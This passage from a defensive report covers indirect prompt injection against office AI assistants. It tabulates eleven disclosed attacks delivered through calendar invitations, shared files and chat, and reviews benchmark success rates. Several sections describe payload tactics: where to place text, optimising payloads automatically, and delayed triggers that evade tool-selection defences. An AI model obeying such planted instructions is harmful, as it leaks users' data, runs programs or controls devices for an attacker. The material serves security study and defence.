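The Outlook entry is the weakest because it relies on one complaint, which can't establish how Outlook normally behaves. *Calendar spam and how it turns into a scam*, a post from a web-hosting company, quotes a person who found a fake invoice in their Outlook calendar in February 2026, although they had turned off automatic acceptance. They suspected it had arrived as a calendar file.

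Google lets administrators restrict collaboration to a list of trusted domains, and since August 2026 they have been able to manage that list automatically. Google presents this mainly as a way to keep data from leaving the company. In its announcement, Google does not mention files that outsiders share with employees, so administrators shouldn't assume that the list would have stopped GeminiJack.

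### Which change would have stopped each attack

The next table separates delivery, reading and action for eleven of the disclosed attacks. The last column gives one change that would have stopped each attack as the researchers demonstrated it. Other changes could also have worked, and an attacker might have found a way around the one listed.

| Attack | What delivered the text | What made the assistant read it | What it did or displayed | One change that would have stopped it |
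|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini opens windows | Calendar invitation | A question about meetings | Controlled home devices | Approval before controlling devices |
| Miggo's meeting leak | Calendar invitation | A question about a free day | Created an event that others could read | Letting others see only free or busy times |
| GeminiJack | Shared document | A search about budgets | Loaded an image from the attacker's server | Blocking images from outside servers |
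| AgentFlayer | File uploaded by the user | A request for a summary | Loaded an image from Azure | Blocking images from outside servers |
| ChatGPT invitation | Calendar invitation | A request to prepare for the day | Sent an email, with the user's approval | No permission to send email |
| Comet invitation | Calendar invitation | A request to accept it | Opened local files | A complete block on local files |
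| Claude Desktop event | Calendar event | A request to deal with recent events | Ran a program | Approval before running programs |
| Slack AI | Post in a public channel | A question about a key | Displayed a link to the attacker's site | Removing links to unapproved sites |
| Copilot diagram | Excel file | A request for a summary | Displayed a button with a link | Removing links from diagrams |
| Copilot font | Shared Word document | A greeting typed in the open document | Loaded a font from the attacker's server | Blocking fonts from outside servers |
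| Copilot Cowork | Skill uploaded by the user | A request for a weekly review | Sent the user a message containing images | Blocking outside images in the agent's messages |

Ten of the eleven changes limit what the assistant may do or display. The exception concerns Miggo's attack, which depended on the setting that let other people read the user's events. Google says people who can see only a user's availability can't get event details.

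Filtering out calendar invitations from strangers would have helped much less. It would have stopped the attack on the windows and the ChatGPT invitation, if the sender was unknown. It might have stopped the Claude Desktop attack, but LayerX does not say how the event reached the calendar. Miggo's attacker would probably have been a colleague or known contact, and the Comet user wanted to accept the invitation. The other six attacks did not use a calendar.

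Turning off automatic searches would not have kept every payload out of the context either, because in five of the attacks the user uploaded the malicious item, opened it or asked the assistant to deal with it. In the other six, the assistant found the payload by itself, so limiting its sources could have helped. For example, disconnecting Drive from Gemini Enterprise would have stopped GeminiJack's planted document.

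Customers also could not make most of the decisive changes themselves, which is why good settings don't make up for a badly designed product. A company could have restricted its calendars to free or busy times, left the mailbox disconnected from ChatGPT or required Claude to ask before running programs. But only Microsoft could remove links from Copilot's diagrams or stop its pages from loading fonts, and only Slack could decide which links Slack AI displayed.

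The changes in the table for the windows and for Claude Desktop depend on someone refusing a request. A request to open the windows is hard to misunderstand if the user has only said thank you. The harm in a computer command is less obvious, especially to a user who has asked the assistant to deal with a list of tasks. Blocking an image or a local file is more reliable, provided the block covers every variant, because nobody has to judge the request.

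Limits on actions also don't prevent false answers, such as a claim that a busy day is free. Delivery and reading settings matter more for these, because they can keep the attacker's text out of the answer.

### What stricter settings cost

The strongest argument for "From everyone" is that people do want to meet strangers. Exame says a stricter setting could keep job interviews, first meetings with suppliers and invitations from new clients off the calendar. The email still arrives, but the user has to notice it and, according to Calendly, click "I know the sender" and accept before the event appears. Calendly, which explains how to switch back to "From everyone", benefits when invitations go straight onto calendars, but the extra steps it describes are real.

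How much this matters depends on the job. Suppose a recruiter gets 20 first invitations from strangers a week and overlooks one in 20 of the emails. She would miss about one interview a week. An engineer who gets one such invitation a month and overlooks the same share would miss one meeting in 20 months. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company might want different settings for different departments, which Google's administrator controls allow. But the recruiter is also an easier target, because an outsider's invitation to an interview, the disguise used in the Comet attack, looks normal to her.

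Brown expected its change to affect mainly people who manage other people's calendars or often meet outsiders. Grossi suggests that they set up a Gmail filter to collect outside invitations under a prominent label. Staff who find the new setting too disruptive can switch back. Mount Holyoke, which made known senders its default on 1 December 2025, also lets users change the setting. Letting users opt out makes the policy easier to accept, but those who receive the most invitations from strangers are also the most likely to switch back.

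The universities made these changes because of scams aimed at people, not assistants. Exame reports a projection by the security firm Sublime Security that phishing through calendar invitations rose by about 33,000% between May and September 2026. The starting number was probably very small, and the projection doesn't estimate attacks on AI assistants. The increase still gives companies a reason to restrict invitations, even if their employees never use Gemini.

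Google also warns that the known-sender option might let senders tell that they are not in the user's contacts. That is awkward if the sender is an acquaintance. It could also help attackers, who would learn that one of their accounts had failed the filter and could try another. Google does not explain how the option might reveal this, so the risk is hard to assess, but it seems small compared with letting every stranger put text on the calendar.

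Restricting what Gemini reads takes away more of the features the company pays for. If an administrator turns off Gmail as a source, users may lose AI summaries in mail search. If Calendar is off, Gemini may be unable to read calendars or schedule meetings from other Workspace applications. Google recommends leaving every source on for the best performance. It also warns that a feature may later require a source that is optional today, so turning off Calendar now could eventually stop other features from working properly.

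## How often these injections succeed in tests, and whether attackers use them

Researchers who disclose an attack have to show that it worked, but not how often. Among the disclosed attacks on office assistants, only the one on Copilot Cowork was reported with a number of trials, and it succeeded in all five. Most evidence on success rates comes from controlled tests, in which researchers plant payloads in mailboxes, calendars and files they control, then give an agent ordinary work to do.

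### AgentDojo's simulated office

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has four simulated environments, two of which resemble office software. The workspace environment has an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive, filled with invented data. Its 40 user tasks include counting the day's appointments, and its six attacker goals include emailing a security code to a stranger. Pairing every task with every goal gives 240 test cases. The Slack environment pairs 21 tasks with five goals, such as sending a colleague a phishing link, for 105 cases.

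AgentDojo places the payload in data that the agent has to read to do the user's task. If the user asks about appointments, the payload is in what the calendar returns. When the agent has finished, a program checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved, such as whether an email containing the code was sent to the attacker's address. The success rate is the share of cases in which the goal was achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge, because a payload that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

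The standard payload in AgentDojo poses as an important message from the user, asking the model to do another job first. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model the paper covers most closely, it succeeded in 47.7% of cases across all four environments and in 92% of cases in the Slack environment. The paper shows the workspace result only in a chart. Its introduction gives a rate of under 25% for the best agents, which doesn't match its results table.

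The Slack figure is poor evidence of how often a planted post like the one in the Slack AI attack would work. The payloads were in web pages that the agent visited, not in chat messages, and attackers controlled much of the text that the agent's tools returned.

Payloads near the end of a tool's output worked best, with an average success rate of up to 70%. Calendars usually list events by time, so an attacker could presumably put a payload there by giving the event a late start time. Addressing the user and the model by their correct names raised the success rate only from 45.8% to 47.7%, but getting either name wrong cut it to about 23%. A colleague would know both names, but an outsider who is unsure of them might do better to leave them out.

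A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent is bad at completing tasks in general. Cohere's Command R+ carried out the attacker's goal in under 1% of cases, but it also completed only a quarter of the ordinary tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark based on AgentDojo, leaves out the workspace tasks because the agents finished neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of cases. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo checks for this problem by also giving the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to see whether the agent can achieve it at all.

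### Payloads written for one model

Attackers can practise on the assistant they want to attack. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured how much this helps. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new payloads for an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, developing them on some of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and testing them on others. The best new payload succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one. The new payloads also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about what the victim's assistant does.

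Google DeepMind tested a calendar attack on Gemini itself. In the scenario that Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe, the attack ran as follows:

1. The user's conversation with Gemini already contains a passport number, and the attacker has shared a calendar event with the user.
2. The user asks Gemini to summarise the invitation to that event.
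3. Gemini fetches the event, which contains the payload.
4. If the attack works, Gemini writes the passport number into the event's description.

This resembles the leak that Miggo disclosed eight months later, but the test gave Gemini a tool for editing existing events, which Gemini Apps lack.

Shi and colleagues had software write the payloads. In their strongest method, one language model proposes payloads, Gemini responds to each in a batch of practice conversations, and a program measures how close each response is to the action the attacker wants. The language model then rewrites the most promising payloads. The final score is the best payload's success rate in new conversations. Creating a highly successful payload against Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

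In the calendar test, the best payload succeeded every time against Gemini 2.0. Google then trained Gemini 2.5 to resist such attacks, but the success rate fell only to 94.6%. In a similar email test, it fell from 99.8% to 53.6%. One likely reason for the difference is that the training included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which the researchers had reserved for testing. The training stopped payloads that ended in random characters from working in the calendar test, but it did not stop payloads in ordinary language, the kind researchers have used against Gemini's calendar.

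Adding a warning after the untrusted text, telling Gemini not to reveal private information, cut the rate in the calendar test sharply, to 6.2%. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that such a warning could also interfere when a user wants to share private information with someone they trust.

They also reran payloads written for Gemini 2.0 against Gemini 2.5, and the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. They write that they would have overestimated the new model's resistance if they had stopped testing there. Google's statement that its fixes held against many variations of the payloads from the 2025 invitation study calls for similar caution, because Google didn't say whether it had adapted the variations to the new defences.

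### Live accounts and a public competition

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested the OpenClaw assistant with real Gmail, Slack, WhatsApp and Telegram accounts that they controlled. They ran 169 attacks on each of five models, including GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. Depending on the model, 2% to 20% of attacks by email succeeded, as did 0% to 50% of attacks in a local text file. The test did not include a calendar.

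All 15 attacks through group chats succeeded on every model. Zhao and colleagues traced this at least partly to OpenClaw, which gave messages from anyone in a group the same label as the user's own requests. Models don't follow labels reliably, but labeling a stranger's messages as the user's seems to make attacks much more likely to succeed. The attacker also addressed the assistant directly, whereas in the Slack AI attack the assistant had to find the attacker's post through a search.

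Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall attack success rate, at 10.7%. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded against it, 15 came through group chats. Changing how OpenClaw labels messages might therefore lower the overall rate more than using a better model would.

AI developers publish their own injection tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. According to Zhao and colleagues, Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers a private benchmark and attacks on coding, computer-use and browser agents. These categories don't separate calendars, shared files and chat from other content, so a company can't use them to compare these routes into its own assistant.

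*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test that includes personal agents as well as coding agents. The security firm Gray Swan collected 85 recordings of agents at work and replayed them on the Beam model with payloads from its automated attacker, Shade. Each payload had to be in a place that any malicious person could reasonably reach and that could hold text of any length. The first condition is more realistic than assuming delivery, but it seems to exclude a company's internal chat channels, where the attacker would have to be a member. Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models, so the report advises caution in comparing Beam with other models.

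Gray Swan also ran a public competition, and CAISI helped analyse the data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one scenario, a marketing email made an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

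These rates aren't directly comparable with Google DeepMind's much higher ones, because the competition counted every attempt, including drafts that a participant tried once and abandoned, while Shi and colleagues reported only their best payload. Participants submitted about 67,600 of their attempts for judging, and 8,648 of those (12.8%) succeeded. That rate is also inflated, because participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit.

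### What the tests leave out

None of these tests reproduces a whole attack on an office product. Some of the differences make attacks look more successful than they would be in practice, and others make them look less so:

| In a real product | In the tests | Effect on the measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing settings may keep the text out | Most tests start with the text already in place | Raises it |
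| A search may not find the item | AgentDojo and the Gemini test make sure that it comes up | Raises it |
| Filters check text, links and images | Shi and colleagues tested Gemini without its product safeguards | Raises it |
| The user may refuse to approve an action | Shi and colleagues assume that every action goes ahead | Raises it |
| The user may notice the item and delete it | No user looks at the calendar or inbox | Raises it, but less if the attacker hides the event |
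| A payload may wait for a later message | Most tests cover a single task or turn | Lowers it |
| The attacker can rewrite the payload and try again | Many tests use a fixed payload once | Lowers it |
| A false answer or a link may be enough | Most tests count only actions, such as sending an email | Lowers it |

How much each difference matters depends on the route. It is reasonable to assume that the agent reads the payload in a calendar, but the same assumption could greatly inflate the success rate for shared documents, because it is harder to get an agent to retrieve them.

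The omission most likely to make tests understate the risk is probably that of delayed triggers. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a defence in which the agent decides which tools it needs before it reads any outside text, and this cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. They warned that an injected instruction could get round the defence by taking effect only when the user later asked for something that required the right tool, which AgentDojo did not test. A year later, Nassi and colleagues used a similar delay to open the windows of a flat. The defence also fails when the user's own task needs the same tools as the attack, as it did in 17% of AgentDojo's cases.

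Approval prompts can distort a result in either direction. Zhao and colleagues built a defence that screens incoming text and then allows each action, blocks it or refers it to a person. None of their attacks succeeded against it with GPT-5.3-Codex, and it interrupted only nine of 899 actions in a separate set of ordinary tasks. But they wrote its rules for these attacks, and they counted an attack as stopped once the system referred it to a person, even though some people would click approve.

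The competition's participants could read the whole conversation before writing a payload, which a stranger sending an invitation can't do. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability within a single turn. That seems too strong, because an attack counted as a failure if the agent's final answer showed any sign of it, even if the agent had carried it out. A careful attacker would also practise first and send only the payload that worked best.

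### One payload, a hundred recipients

An attacker who wants to get into a company doesn't need to succeed with any particular employee. Suppose that each invitation has a 1% chance of success, after allowing for recipients whose calendars reject it or who never ask their assistant about the day. The chance that it fails with one person is 0.99. If 100 recipients are independent of one another, the chance that it fails with all of them is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

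1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.37 = 0.63

The attacker therefore has a 63% chance of at least one success. With 299 recipients, the chance passes 95%.

The recipients may not be independent, however, because they all use the same model behind the same filters. If a payload has a 10% chance of getting past the company's filter, and each assistant then has a 10% chance of obeying it, each recipient still faces a 1% risk. But nine times out of ten the filter stops all 100 invitations, so the chance of at least one success is only about 10%. When the payload does get through, the attacker can expect about ten victims. The average number of victims is one in both examples, but with shared defences attacks succeed less often and affect more people when they do.

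An average success rate can be a misleading guide to how often attacks succeed when repeated. CAISI tried five attacks, which had an average success rate of 57%. When it repeated each attack 25 times, the average rate of at least one success rose only to 80%, because some attacks succeeded much less often than others. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, practically every attack would have succeeded at least once.

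Some things do vary between recipients, such as what else is on their calendars, how they phrase their questions and the randomness in the model's answers. An attacker can add variety by changing the wording of the payloads. Using several companies' assistants would protect a business less than it might expect, because Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across several families of models.

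### Whether criminals use them

No published account appears to confirm that criminals have used prompt injections in calendars, shared documents or workplace chat. Google knew of no criminals using the 2025 invitation attacks, and Slack found no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data when it patched Slack AI.

Zorz's *Quarantined, but still on your calendar* (2026) and TechSpot's *The calendar invite is the new phishing vector* cover the rise in calendar phishing, which targets people rather than their AI assistants. Criminals therefore already know how to get text onto strangers' calendars, and would only have to change the text to target the assistants.

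*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools to attack AI agents this way. This suggests interest, but it doesn't show that they have used the tools, and many agents have nothing to do with office software. Headlines that mention "hackers" are also weak evidence of criminal use. *Вы видите приглашение, ИИ — приказ* (Antipov, 2026) attributes an attack called PromptSpy to "hackers" in its headline, but WIRED used the same word for Nassi and colleagues, who attacked only their own accounts.

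The lack of confirmed cases is some evidence against a large, crude campaign. If thousands of people had received invitations full of commands to Gemini, somebody would probably have noticed and posted a picture of one. The lack of cases is much weaker evidence against a careful attack on a single company. Google looks for real injections on the public web partly because the web is easy to observe, and outsiders can't search private calendars, files and chats in the same way.

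A victim may also never learn what happened, since assistants such as Slack AI and Copilot don't keep a full record of what they did. A company that discovers a leaked password may blame an ordinary phishing email. If each successful theft had only a one in 20 chance of leading to a published report identifying the injection, there would be a 36% chance that 20 thefts produced no such report.

The companies that run these products can more easily find out whether attackers use these injections, because they can search their own systems for text that resembles known payloads. A payload like Miggo's would be harder to find because it reads like something a user might have asked for.
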